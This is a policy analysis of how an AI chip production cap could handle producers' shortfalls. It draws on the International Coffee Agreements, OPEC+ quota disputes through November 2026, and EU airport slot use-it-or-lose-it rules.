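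Memory is harder to replace. All three HBM makers sell much of their output well in advance, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had found buyers for all its 2026 production. Memory also competes with processors for factory space, because TSMC uses its 3 nm lines to make some of the base dies at the bottom of HBM stacks.

A yield failure can free some memory, though. If Samsung's processor dies fail, the HBM intended for them is left over, and its owner could sell it to a TSMC customer, but only if that customer's chip uses the same generation of HBM.

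### What a cap would change

How much the machines left idle by a cap would help depends on which producer falls short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TSMC could make 9 million AI chips a year, Samsung 600,000 and Intel 400,000, and that a cap of 6 million gave each a quota of 60 percent of its capacity.

| Producer | Capacity | Quota | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 9,000,000 | 5,400,000 | 3,600,000 |
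| Samsung | 600,000 | 360,000 | 240,000 |
| Intel | 400,000 | 240,000 | 160,000 |

Reallocation could cover a failure at a small producer, but not a large shortfall at TSMC. If Samsung made nothing, TSMC could make the missing 360,000 chips with a tenth of its idle capacity. If TSMC fell short by a third of its quota, or 1.8 million chips, Samsung and Intel together could make only 400,000 of them, even with every machine running and every yield on target.

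The machines might not stay idle, however, because the cap would apply only to AI chips. TSMC would try to sell the freed capacity to makers of phone and laptop processors, some of whom are short of 3 nm wafers now. It already shifts capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes. To use a reallocated quota, TSMC would have to take that capacity back from those customers, which could mean waiting for their orders to finish. The slack would shrink further over several years, because a foundry has little reason to buy machines that its quota doesn't allow it to use.

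Even a foundry with idle machines needs several months' notice to make the missing chips. A wafer on an advanced node spends roughly three to five months in the fab, and packaging and testing take another month or two. For a quota that runs from January to December, the receiving foundry would have to start the extra wafers by about the end of June. If the quota holder declared a shortfall by then, the receiving foundry could make up the missing chips in the same year. A shortfall discovered in October would be too late to make up unless the agreement allowed delivery in the following year.

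### What could be filled within a year

| Shortfall | Could others fill it within a year? |
|---|---|
| Samsung, Intel or Rapidus falls short, and the cap has left TSMC with idle machines | Yes, with chips TSMC already makes, if notice comes by about midyear |
| The same producers fall short, and TSMC's lines are full | Only by taking wafers from phone, laptop or other customers |
| A customer needs the same chip from a new foundry | No, unless it has already prepared a second version |
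| TSMC loses a large part of its output | No, because the others are too small |
| HBM or advanced packaging runs short worldwide | No |

The first case is the most likely to arise under a reallocation rule, because smaller producers with new processes are the most likely to fall short. In that case, the extra quota would go to TSMC, which is already the largest producer. Samsung or Intel could also receive quota, but only if they had a working process, customers with finished designs and idle machines at the same time. Quota for a single year wouldn't persuade either of them to build more capacity, because a new fab would take at least three years to reach full output.

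## How did the coffee agreements redistribute shortfalls?

Under the coffee agreements, exporting countries that could not fill their quotas had to say so early, and other exporters could then use the unfilled amounts for the rest of the year. Governments wrote two versions of this rule, in 1976 and 1983. Both had the weakness that admitting to a shortfall made it harder for a country to defend its quota in the next round of talks.

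The International Coffee Agreements of 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983 were treaties between coffee-exporting and coffee-importing countries. They relied mainly on export quotas for each exporting country, intended to stop prices from collapsing. Quotas applied from 1963 to 1972, from 1980 to early 1986 and from late 1987 to July 1989. Exporters had tried to limit sales on their own in the late 1950s, but *International Coffee Agreement, 1968*, a World Bank study (Singh, 1968), explains that they could hardly enforce the limits without the importers. Under the treaties, importing members turned away other members' coffee if it arrived without a certificate of origin.

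The International Coffee Council, on which every member had a seat, set a global quota for each coffee year (1 October to 30 September) and divided most of it according to basic quotas. The global quota corresponds roughly to the cap in an AI chip agreement, and a basic quota to a producer's baseline. But the coffee cap covered exports to member countries, not production, and was meant to support prices. When prices rose far enough, the quotas stopped applying, which would make no sense for a cap meant to limit AI.

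### Before 1976

The 1968 agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, 1968) had no procedure for transferring one country's shortfall to another. Exporters had to report by the end of the eighth month whether they had enough coffee to fill their quotas. The Council could then raise the annual quotas, but with a few exceptions it had to raise them all by the same percentage. If countries holding a tenth of the total quota could ship nothing, the Council would have had to raise every quota, including theirs, by about 11 percent to replace the missing coffee.

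Pieterse and Silvis (1988) report in *The World Coffee Market and the International Coffee Agreement* that Brazil and other large exporters also left part of their quotas unfilled in the late 1960s and early 1970s to keep prices up. The United States, the largest importer, did not want to support a producers' cartel, and this dispute was one of several that ended the first period of quotas in December 1972.

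### The 1976 rule and its bonus

Article 40 of the 1976 agreement introduced real redistribution. *International Coffee Agreement 1976* (Tractatenblad, 1976) defines a shortfall as the difference between what a country may export to the quota markets in a coffee year and what it does export. Each exporting country had to declare any shortfall it expected so that others could export that amount in the same year.

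The two main types of coffee are Arabica and Robusta, and a roaster can't swap one for the other without changing the taste. The Council therefore had to offer 70 percent of a declared shortfall first to exporters of the same type, and 30 percent first to exporters of the other type. Within each group it divided the offer in proportion to basic quotas, so the largest exporters got the largest offers.

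A country that declared within the first six months, by the end of March, got part of the amount back. Its quota for the next year rose by 30 percent of what it had declared and not exported. The countries that had taken up the shortfall paid for this out of their own quotas, in proportion to how much each had taken. If a country declared a shortfall of 100,000 bags of Robusta and others took up all of it, quotas would change like this:

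| | Year of the shortfall | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Country that declared | −100,000 | +30,000 |
| Other Robusta exporters | +70,000 | −21,000 |
| Arabica exporters | +30,000 | −9,000 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The changes cancel out within each year, so the bonus did not raise the cap. The declaring country permanently lost 70,000 bags, but its basic quota stayed the same. The rule combined reallocation for one period with a 30 percent carry-over. It applied whatever the cause of the shortfall, so the Council did not have to decide whether a country was at fault.

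The six-month deadline would suit chips fairly well, since a foundry with idle machines needs about half a year to make extra chips. Dividing the shortfall in proportion to baseline quotas would be more awkward, because TSMC would have a far larger share of an AI chip cap than the roughly 30 percent of basic quotas that Brazil held in the early 1980s. TSMC would therefore be offered nearly all of any shortfall at Samsung or Intel.

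The bonus was available for only three coffee years. A frost in 1975 destroyed half of Brazil's coffee trees and pushed up prices, and quotas did not return until 1980. The 1983 agreement replaced the rule in October of that year.

### Carry-over, stocks and penalties

Three other articles also affected what happened to unused quota.

The Council split each annual quota into quarterly quotas of about 25 percent, and Article 36 let a country that shipped less than its quota in one quarter add the balance to the next. The 1968 agreement had expressly limited this to the same coffee year. The 1976 and 1983 agreements dropped that wording, but both measured shortfalls over a coffee year, so any balance left when the year ended on 30 September presumably lapsed. Under a similar rule, a foundry whose new node was one quarter late would lose none of its annual quota if it could make a year's worth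 of chips in the nine months to December.

Article 35 was a way to move quota gradually towards countries that could use it. Exporters would share 70 percent of the annual quota according to their basic quotas, and the other 30 percent according to their coffee stocks, which independent inspectors checked. A country with poor harvests would run down its stocks and get a smaller quota the next year, without anyone having to prove that it had fallen short. Unless the Council set a different limit, no exporter could receive more than 40 percent of the stock-based part, or 12 percent of the total quota. The cap mattered because Brazil had at times held about 80 percent of the world's stocks.

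A chip agreement could use a similar formula, with inspected working capacity in place of stocks. TSMC has so much of the world's capacity that a 40 percent limit would affect it every year. But members never applied the formula, so the coffee agreements offer no evidence on how well it works. Pieterse and Silvis found that exporters instead renegotiated the shares each year, and that Brazil's resistance was the main obstacle.

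Under Article 42, a country lost 110 bags from later quotas for each 100 bags it exported over its quarterly quota. After a third offence it also lost its votes, and the Council could expel it. Both the 1976 and the 1983 agreements treated the deducted coffee as a shortfall, so other exporters could ship that amount and the penalty did not reduce importers' supply. Under the 1962 agreement (UK Treaty Series, 1965), first offenders lost only the amount of the excess, so overshipping was little more than borrowing from a later quota.

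### The 1983 rule

The United States wanted a stricter rule on declaring shortfalls in the 1983 agreement. At a hearing published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Enabling Legislation for the 1983 International Coffee Agreement* (1983), Michael Smith, the deputy US trade representative, said the new provisions would keep quotas realistic and that exporters who failed to declare shortfalls in time would get smaller quotas the following year. The new agreement also dropped the 30 percent bonus and the 70/30 split between types of coffee, though Smith's prepared statement doesn't mention the bonus.

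The new Article 40 in the *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (UK Treaty Series, 1986) still required exporters to declare expected shortfalls and still allowed others to ship the coffee in the same year. If a country had not declared a shortfall by the sixth month, the Council had to add the missing amount to the next year's quota and divide it only among countries that had no undeclared shortfalls.

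On its face, this penalty was milder than Smith described. If a country with 6 million bags of a 60 million bag total failed to declare a shortfall of 300,000 bags, the Council would add 300,000 bags to the next year's total and give them all to other countries. If nothing else changed, the country would keep its 6 million bags, and its share would fall from 10 percent to 9.95 percent. Its quota would shrink in bags only if the Council set a lower total to make room for the extra coffee. The agreement also required the Council to write detailed rules for enforcing declarations by the end of the 1983/84 coffee year, and those may have been tougher.

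The 1983 agreement also narrowed "shortfall" to amounts that could be identified in the first six months, either because the country announced that it would export less or because its stocks and forecast crop were too small. Any other gap was an "undershipment". If a harvest failed in June, the resulting gap was an undershipment, and Article 40 provided no way to redistribute it. Under the same definitions, a late chip node would usually count as a shortfall, and a yield problem that first appeared in the autumn as an undershipment.

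The forecast test also gave the Council grounds to find a shortfall even if the country denied having one. An AI chip agreement could use inspectors' estimates of wafer starts and yield in a similar way, though chipmakers guard their yield data much more closely than governments guard crop forecasts.

Under Article 31, a group of small exporters shared 4.2 percent of the global quota. If one declared a shortfall, the Council offered it only to the others in the group, so Brazil and Colombia could not gain from a bad harvest in Bolivia or Malawi. This clause did more than any other in the four agreements to keep unused quota away from the largest producer, but it depended on enough small exporters having coffee to spare. A similar reserve for Samsung, Intel and Rapidus might often go unused, since all three could be struggling with new nodes in the same year.

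### What happened in practice

Exporters as a group nearly filled their quotas. The figures below, from Pieterse and Silvis, are in millions of 60-kilogram bags.

| Coffee year | Global quota at the start | Global quota at the end | Exports to members | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980/81 | 57.4 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 7.8 |
| 1981/82 | 56.0 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 9.0 |
| 1982/83 | 52.8 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 10.5 |
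| 1983/84 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 1984/85 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 11.4 |

The largest gap between quota and exports was 0.8 million bags, or about 1.5 percent, in 1981/82. Pieterse and Silvis also give a final quota of 55.1 million for that year, which would make the gap smaller. But these are totals for all exporters, so they don't show how much quota was redistributed under Article 40. A small gap could mean that redistribution worked well, or that few countries fell short in the first place.

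Changes to the global quota were much larger than the shortfalls. In 1980/81 the quota fell by 6 million bags during the year because prices were low, and in 1983/84 it rose by 4 million. If shortfalls made coffee scarce, the resulting price rise could trigger a larger quota for every exporter, whether or not anyone had declared a shortfall. This happened when some African exporters could not fill their quotas, and the global quota rose by a million bags. Pieterse and Silvis date the increase to May 1986, but quotas were no longer in force by then, so it was probably a year earlier. An AI chip cap would not rise in response to scarcity unless its rules provided for it.

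Countries fell short of their quotas for different reasons. Harvests failed in several West African countries in 1982/83, and political conflict disrupted transport in Ethiopia in 1984/85. When quotas suddenly rose, landlocked Uganda and Burundi, and even Colombia with its own ports, had the extra coffee but struggled to ship it in time. A foundry could similarly have good dies but no packaging slots.

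Exporters failed to declare their shortfalls several times, which caused serious disputes in the Council. Pieterse and Silvis attribute this mainly to bargaining. Exporters negotiated their shares every year, and a country that had officially admitted a shortfall was in a poor position to ask for the same quota again. The treaty treated a declared shortfall as temporary, but other countries could still bring it up in the next negotiation. A foundry would have the same worry if governments often renegotiated quotas, however generous the formal rule. Whether it would benefit from declaring a shortfall also depends on what inspectors could find out for themselves.

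Brazil did declare shortfalls around 1980, while it was rebuilding its stocks after the frost. Angola went further and agreed to a smaller quota in 1980, after civil war had wrecked its coffee industry from 1975 onwards. Other exporters could then have larger quotas without anyone else giving anything up. This is the clearest case in the coffee agreements of a lasting reallocation that members accepted, and it came when nobody could expect Angola to recover soon. The nearest chip equivalent would be a company that had closed a fab or abandoned a node, as Intel did when it cancelled 20A, rather than one with a bad first year.

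Importers also suspected that some exporters were deliberately holding coffee back to raise prices, and the United States made this argument at a Council meeting in 1985. Some exporters were said to be waiting for the Brazilian winter, from May to August, when a frost might make their coffee more valuable. Exporters replied that shipments followed the harvest and that their ports were slow. The annual totals give little support to the importers' complaint, although Pieterse and Silvis allow that it may have been fair for particular types of coffee.

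Countries with growing harvests had more coffee than their quotas allowed them to sell to members. They sold the excess to non-members, largely in the Eastern bloc, at prices that fell to half the member price by mid-1984. Indonesia sold about 2.6 million bags this way in 1984/85, roughly as much as its quota. It had plenty of coffee to cover other countries' shortfalls, but these were redistributed in proportion to existing quotas. Indonesia had less than 5 percent of the basic quotas, so it would have received only a small part of each shortfall.

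### The Brazilian drought

A drought in 1985 severely damaged Brazil's next crop. Prices rose quickly, and in February 1986 they passed the level at which the agreement suspended all quotas. Article 40 was therefore never applied to the largest shortfall of the decade. Brazil's quota would otherwise have been roughly 17 million bags a year. Even with every exporter free to sell without limit, supply did not catch up with demand. A large loss of output at TSMC would leave a similar shortage.

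Once prices fell back below about 134.5 US cents a pound, the Council could have restored quotas, but members could not agree on how to divide them. At the September 1986 Council meeting, seven exporting countries asked for larger shares. Their harvests had grown because the high prices of the late 1970s had encouraged farmers to plant more trees. Brazil, meanwhile, could not have filled its quota for 1986/87.

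The importers sided with the seven. According to Pieterse and Silvis, this was the first time that importers had actively tried to influence how exporters divided the quota. They wanted the Council finally to apply the formula in Article 35, which would have cut Brazil's share because the drought had left it with low stocks. Allen Wallis, a senior State Department official, argued that "unfilled quotas should be reallocated to others quickly and efficiently". Importers also thought that relying less on Brazil would make supply steadier. Brazil's crop had nearly doubled from 16.2 million bags in 1982/83 to 30.4 million the next year, and sudden drops in its output had repeatedly driven up prices.

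Brazil refused to accept a smaller quota. Coffee brought in about a tenth of its export earnings, which it needed to pay its foreign debts. It could also point out that droughts are temporary. No country had enough votes to veto a Council decision alone, but quotas would have done little to support prices without Brazil, which held almost a third of them. Quotas remained suspended into 1987.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The drought was temporary and on its own justified lending Brazil's unused quota to others for a year or two, but the growth of Indonesia and other exporters was lasting and justified changing the baselines. Members had put off that change for so long that the exporters with growing harvests used Brazil's bad year to demand it. When the first agreement took effect in 1963, Bilder, a lawyer who had led the drafting group at the treaty conference, warned in *The International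 Coffee Agreement* that it tended to protect established producers at the expense of newer ones whose trees were just starting to bear.

Brazil was both the largest coffee exporter and one of the least reliable, so its shortfalls gave smaller exporters a chance to grow. Among chipmakers, the smaller ones are more likely to fall short, so a dispute like that of 1986 would probably end with pressure to move quota from them to TSMC. The coffee dispute still suggests reviewing baselines on a fixed schedule, separately from any single year's shortfall, so that a producer can admit to a bad year without risking its long-term share.

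### The end of quotas

Members restored quotas in October 1987, under a compromise that reduced Brazil's share only slightly. The 1983 agreement was due to expire in September 1989, and talks on a successor broke down over many of the same issues. The United States and several Latin American exporters of mild Arabica wanted larger quotas for those coffees, which roasters increasingly preferred, and an end to cheap sales to non-members. Brazil again refused to give up a significant part of its share. The Council suspended quotas in July 1989 and never restored them.

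Allocation was one of several causes. The discounts to non-members angered importers, who felt they were paying extra so that the Eastern bloc could drink cheap coffee. The United States had joined in the 1960s partly out of fear that falling coffee prices would help communism spread in Latin America, and by 1989 that fear had faded. But the dispute over shares made the other problems harder to solve. Exporters with too little quota had the most reason to sell to non-members, and importers could not get more of the coffee they wanted unless other exporters lost quota.

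The average price of coffee fell from about 116 US cents a pound in 1988 to about 72 cents in 1990. Most exporters would probably have earned more by keeping the old shares, including those who thought them unfair.

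## What does OPEC do when members cannot fill their quotas?

When a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, can't fill its quota, the quota normally goes unused. If the member keeps falling short, the others may eventually insist on a smaller one. They did this to several African members in 2023, and Angola left as a result. A more careful attempt to adjust quotas, using independent estimates of what each country can produce, stalled on 29 November 2026.

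Since late 2016, OPEC has coordinated output with Russia and other producers in a wider group, OPEC+, which pumps about half the world's oil. Each country has a baseline, and ministers set its quota by adding to or subtracting from it (The New Arab, *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*). OPEC+ limits production rather than exports, so its quotas are more like AI chip quotas than the coffee quotas were. But OPEC+ exists to support prices, and oil importers have no vote in it.

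### No standing rule

Neither OPEC nor OPEC+ appears ever to have had a standing rule that passes one member's shortfall to another. Their rules deal with overproduction, and a country that produces less than its quota owes nothing. In June 2023, OPEC repeated that countries that exceed their quotas must make up for it with extra cuts. Seven members owed such cuts in May 2025, according to S&P Global's *OPEC+ retains 3.6 mil b/d of group-wide cuts through 2026* (2025), and Iraq and Kazakhstan had the most persistent trouble making them.

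OPEC came closest to a standing arrangement for covering shortfalls in March 1983, when it gave every member except Saudi Arabia a quota. Saudi Arabia would supply whatever else the market needed, up to an overall ceiling, which in principle included any other member's shortfall. But demand was weak and other members were exceeding their quotas, so Saudi Arabia had to keep cutting its own output. By the summer of 1985 it was producing little more than 2 million barrels a day, about half what it had produced two years earlier, and it gave up the role.

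At other times, OPEC members have improvised. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they let countries with spare capacity replace the lost oil, and Saudi Arabia gained the most. In January 2003, after a strike shut down much of Venezuela's oil industry, they raised the overall ceiling by 1.5 million barrels a day and shared the increase in proportion to existing quotas. Venezuela therefore got a larger quota that it could not use, the same flaw as in the 1968 coffee agreement.

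Members argued openly about reallocation in 2018. By May they had cut output by 50% more than they had promised, mainly because Venezuela's industry was collapsing. OPEC decided in June that members should return to the total cut they had promised, but did not say who could produce the extra oil. Saudi Arabia took the decision to mean that any member with spare capacity could produce it, and by November had raised its output by about a million barrels a day. Iran's oil minister, Bijan Zanganeh, insisted that no country could take over another's share. Iran had a strong interest in preventing this because American sanctions were about to cut its exports. OPEC never made the Saudi interpretation a rule.

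### The shortfalls of 2021 to 2023

OPEC+ cut production deeply when the pandemic began and gradually reversed the cuts in 2021 and 2022. Every month it raised the total quota and divided the increase among all members with quotas. Nigeria's and Angola's quotas rose while their output was falling, so each increase widened the gap between the two. Underinvestment was the main problem in Angola, and Nigeria also suffered from theft and sabotage. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions pushed Russian output below its quota too.

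According to internal figures reported in the press, OPEC+ produced about 1.45 million barrels a day less than its combined target in March 2022 and about 3.58 million less in August, a shortfall of roughly 8 percent. Russia accounted for more than a million barrels a day of the August shortfall, Nigeria for about 700,000 and Angola for more than 300,000.

No OPEC+ member had the right to make up another's shortfall. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had most of the spare capacity but largely kept to their own quotas. In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that some members were considering exempting Russia from its target, which could have let the two Gulf countries produce more. Within days, OPEC+ instead approved a larger monthly increase and divided it among its members, including Russia.

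Some of the missing oil came from storage. MEES, a Middle Eastern oil newsletter, reports that ministers met briefly on 31 March 2022 and approved another routine increase, while the White House announced a record release from American reserves. It planned to sell 180 million barrels over six months, or about a million a day. A chip agreement that restricted stockpiles would have no comparable reserve to draw on.

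The unfilled quotas also made OPEC+'s next cut smaller than it looked. In October 2022 the group lowered its combined target by 2 million barrels a day, but the Saudi energy minister expected actual output to fall by only 1 to 1.1 million. Countries already producing less than their new quotas did not have to cut. If a regulator lowered an AI chip cap by 10 percent while some producers were below their quotas, actual production might also fall by much less than 10 percent.

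The African shortfalls persisted in May 2023, when Nigeria produced 1.43 million barrels a day against a quota of 1.742 million and Angola produced 1.11 million against 1.455 million, according to S&P Global (2023). Of OPEC's five members in sub-Saharan Africa, only Gabon had been meeting its recent targets.

OPEC could tolerate this for years because the other members benefited. Less oil from Nigeria meant higher prices for theirs, and leaving the gap unfilled spared them a yearly argument over who should fill it. Buyers lost out. In the coffee agreements, buyers had half the votes, and they pressed for reallocation in 1986. A chip agreement would probably come under similar pressure if it gave a vote to countries that buy AI chips but don't make them.

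The parties to an agreement meant to limit AI would have their own reason to leave shortfalls unfilled, since producing fewer chips than planned would not defeat its purpose. But they would have to accept higher chip prices, whereas OPEC wants higher oil prices.

### The 2023 reset

On 4 June 2023, OPEC+ lowered the 2024 quotas of countries that had been falling short and raised that of the Emirates, which had long complained about having to leave so much capacity idle. The largest changes, in millions of barrels a day, were:

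| Country | 2023 quota | Output in May 2023 | 2024 quota set in June | Final 2024 quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.742 | 1.43 | 1.380 | 1.500 |
| Angola | 1.455 | 1.11 | 1.280 | 1.110 |
| Russia | 10.478 | 9.53 | 9.828 | 9.949 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.019 | about 2.9 | 3.219 | 3.219 |

Most of the quota that other countries lost in the reset went to no other member, although S&P Global described the reset in another report as "redistributing allocations in favor of the UAE". WorkBoat's *OPEC holds course in 2023* puts the total target for 2024 at 1.4 million barrels a day less than in 2023. Since the Emirates gained 200,000, other countries must have lost about 1.6 million between them, so the reset reallocated about an eighth of the quota it took away.

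Moving the quota could still have increased the supply of oil, because the countries that lost it had mostly not been using it and the Emirates had wells ready to produce the extra 200,000 barrels.

The African members objected to the measurement as much as to the result. "They were using December to April, which was our worst time," one delegate told S&P Global. Angola's oil minister left for the airport before the formal meeting began. As a compromise, the group gave African producers until November to show that they could produce more, and had three consultancies check the figures for Nigeria, Angola and Congo. Russia could similarly dispute its number. OPEC+ based Russia's target on outside estimates of its February 2023 output, and raised it by 121,000 barrels a day nine days after the meeting, MEES reported.

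The extra months helped Nigeria and hurt Angola. Karim Fawaz, an analyst at S&P Global, had said in June that countries with problems above ground, such as Nigeria, would recover more easily than countries like Angola, whose fields needed heavy investment. In November, OPEC+ raised Nigeria's 2024 target to 1.5 million barrels a day and cut Angola's to 1.11 million, matching its May output, according to SweetCrude Reports. A foundry with good machines but a bad yield is somewhat like Nigeria, in that six months might be enough for it to improve, while a foundry that hasn't finished its fab is more like Angola.

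Angola had asked for 1.18 million barrels a day. It rejected the lower figure, announced on 21 December 2023 that it was leaving OPEC, and was out by January. The difference was only 70,000 barrels a day, and Angola was struggling to produce even the lower amount. But Angola needed investors to revive its fields, and African delegates conceded to S&P Global that the new quotas sent a message to investors. Samsung, Intel and Rapidus would have a similar worry about customers. A chip designer choosing a foundry for 2029 might take a quota cut in 2027 as an official forecast of failure, even if the foundry could not have used the lost quota.

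### Measuring capacity every year

The 2023 reset was supposed to lead to a review of every country's baseline for 2025. OPEC+ postponed it twice, first to 2026 and then to 2027. In May 2025 OPEC+ told OPEC's secretariat to design a method, and ministers approved the method on 30 November.

Production baselines would depend on maximum sustainable capacity, which Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) defines as the average maximum amount of crude oil that a country can produce within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. The 90-day limit excludes oil that would take years of drilling to reach, and the full-year requirement excludes brief surges. Counting maintenance prevents a country from overstating its capacity by ignoring the time its wells are closed for repairs.

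The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton would assess 19 of the 22 members. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, all under American sanctions, objected to an American firm, and the sanctions might have made the work difficult anyway. OPEC+ expected to appoint an Indian firm for Russia and Venezuela, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Iran chose to rely on production figures, which Argus Media reported would be its average output in August, September and October 2026.

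That exception shows the risk of using recent output as a baseline. OPEC+ agreed to it before anyone knew that the three months would fall during a war between Iran and the United States. By May 2026, an American blockade of Iranian ports had helped reduce Iran's output to 2.65 million barrels a day. The exception had little immediate effect because Iran was exempt from production targets, but a country with a quota could have lost much of it. A chip agreement might also need more than one assessor, since SMIC would probably not welcome American auditors into its fabs.

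The first assessment was to run from January to September 2026, and countries could have their figures updated every year. For the 2028 figures, they would prepare data in January and February 2027, and the assessment would begin in March. Yearly updates lower the stakes of each round, because a country that recovers can ask for a higher figure a year later. They also let countries reopen any argument about the method every year.

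Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the Saudi energy minister, argued that the process "rewards those who invest in their upstream" (finding and producing oil). The assessors would consider planned drilling and new projects. He had a point, because the old baselines had given the Emirates little return on the capacity it had built, while countries with declining fields kept quotas they couldn't fill.

Rewarding larger fabs with larger quotas could backfire for AI chips, because producers would have a reason to build more capacity than the cap allowed them to use. A country could then leave the agreement and run its fabs at full capacity. Counting planned projects toward quotas would also give quotas to the plants most likely to be late, as Samsung's Taylor fab was.

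### The dispute of 2026

The Emirates quit OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, before the assessment was finished, in a dispute over its quota, according to AFP's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). OPEC+ had raised that quota more than once. Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *OPEC+ extends voluntary cuts into Q4 2024, wider reductions into 2025* lists the Emirates' 2025 quota as 3.519 million barrels a day, half a million more than in 2023. After the 2023 reset, OPEC+ therefore lost a country that thought its quota had been cut too deeply and, later, the main country the reset had favoured. OPEC+ has carried on without them, but a chip cap could not survive the departure of Taiwan, and with it TSMC.

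Meanwhile, the war had caused the largest shortfall in OPEC+'s history. Fighting began on 28 February and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route most Gulf oil takes to the sea. Argus Media estimated that the 17 countries with targets produced 24.46 million barrels a day in May, against a combined target of 33.70 million. Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Kuwait accounted for more than nine-tenths of the gap. A delegate told Argus that members shared an understanding that none would exceed its target to make up for oil lost in the war.

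Members probably gave up little under the understanding. Most of OPEC+'s spare capacity was in the same Gulf countries that could no longer export, so few others could have produced much more. A chip agreement would be in the same position if an earthquake or blockade stopped production at TSMC.

OPEC+ kept raising the three Gulf countries' quotas on paper so that they could increase output as soon as the strait reopened. Iraq's recovery suggests that this was sensible. The country produced 1.55 million barrels a day in May and about 4.5 million in October. A baseline set from its May output would have been about a third of what it produced in October.

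By November, the consultants had assessed Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, and Iraq rejected the figure. Several numbers were then in circulation for the same country:

| Figure for Iraq | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Current quota | 4.431 |
| October output, according to outside sources | 4.491 |
| October output, according to Iraq | nearly 4.9 |
| Capacity, according to the consultants | 4.9 |
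| Capacity, according to Iraq's oil minister | 5.2 |
| Quota that Iraq wants for 2027 | 5.9 |

Iraq was asking for a quota 700,000 barrels a day larger than the capacity its minister claimed, which would have guaranteed a shortfall. It may have been leaving room to bargain, or counting on future expansion. Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* (2026) gives the output figures and the minister's claim, and Waters' *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* gives the desired quota.

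Iraq and the outside sources disagreed by about 400,000 barrels a day about how much oil it had produced in October, more than the 300,000 gap between the consultants' estimate of its capacity and the minister's. Independent assessors can't settle an argument about capacity until the parties agree on output.

*OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan also considered its assessment too low. Kazakhstan had produced about 270,000 barrels a day more than its target in May, by Argus Media's estimate. Overproduction breaches the agreement, but it is also good evidence of capacity. A review based on capacity can therefore help countries that broke their quotas, unless the assessors ignore output above quota.

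Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, told AFP that each country that had produced too little had "a credible argument that the shortfall is temporary". Wars in the Gulf and Ukraine had damaged oil facilities, and nobody could say how much capacity would return. OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham al-Ghais, had praised the process in mid-November as independent and objective. It may well have been, but the disagreement was partly about future capacity, which measuring existing wells could not settle.

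On 29 November, ministers postponed the new baselines. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* reports that they endorsed the assessments as a reference but gave countries until the end of March 2027 to discuss their figures with the consultants. A decision is due on 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit. Delegates expected existing targets to stay in force for the first quarter, although the group did not publish its usual list of quotas for the new year.

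A day later, Al-Monitor's *Iraq leans toward OPEC suspension after capacity review dispute* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Iraq was considering suspending its membership. The Iraqi oil ministry denied this. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2 December 2026) quotes the ministry calling the dispute purely technical. The ministry had issued a similar denial in June, after reports that Iraq might leave over its quota.

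The delay leaves OPEC+ with another large shortfall. Waters reports that Rystad expects the 17 countries to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, against quotas totalling 34.45 million. Rystad also expects demand for their oil to be only 28.5 million. Giving the unused quota of more than 2 million barrels a day to other producers would add to the surplus, so there is little pressure to do it. A regulator would probably find unused chip quota much harder to ignore, because AI chips are still scarce in late 2026.

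An AI chip agreement could copy OPEC's usual practice and let each year's shortfall lapse. This would avoid a yearly contest over unused quota, and a foundry would not lose future quota because of one bad year. But the agreement would still need to revise baselines occasionally, or it would end up like OPEC in 2022, with large quotas for producers that couldn't use them and idle capacity elsewhere. Basing revisions on capacity is fairer to a producer in temporary trouble than basing them on recent output, though it leaves more room for dispute. The consultants and Iraq's oil minister were about 6 percent apart, and forecasts of a foundry's yield on a new process could easily differ by more than that.

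## What do use-it-or-lose-it rules make quota holders do?

A producer that can permanently lose unused quota has a reason to use it wastefully. At least one large airline has said it ran flights only to keep its airport slots. The United States reassigns unused sugar import quotas to other countries for that year only, which removes this reason. But it also means exporting countries can hold shares they don't fill for a very long time.

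### How an airline keeps its slots

A slot is permission to take off or land at a crowded airport at a particular time. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993) governs slots in the EU and, in amended form, in the UK. Airlines hold slots in series, such as 9 am every Tuesday for a summer. An airline that uses at least 80 percent of a series may have it again the next summer, with no limit on renewals.

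In a 31-week summer, the airline has to fly at least 25 times. If it flies only 24 times without a valid excuse, it loses the whole series, not just the seven slots it missed. Lost slots go into a pool, and new entrants (broadly, airlines with only a handful of slots at that airport) get priority for half of them.

An airline can also return slots by 31 January for the summer season or 31 August for the winter season. Returned slots don't count against the 80 percent use requirement, but the airline loses the right to have them back the next year. An airline that expects only one bad season therefore has little reason to return slots early.

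The regulation excuses non-use only for a fixed list of reasons. The main ones are the grounding of an aircraft type, the closure of an airport or airspace, serious disruption at an airport, and strikes or similar action that make flying impossible. It can also excuse an airline while the airline reorganises its finances under a temporary licence.

Airport Coordination Limited (ACL), which allocates slots at UK airports, reads the list narrowly. ACL's *Guidance on the Interpretation of Justified Non-Utilisation of Slots* (2024) rejects late delivery of aircraft, crew shortages, ordinary mechanical faults and weak demand. Airlines must count slots unused for those reasons toward the 20 percent they may leave unused. Relief generally lasts only for the season in which the problem first appears, because the airline can foresee it after that. Other airlines may use the excused slots in the meantime,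 but gain no right to keep them.

### Flights run to keep slots

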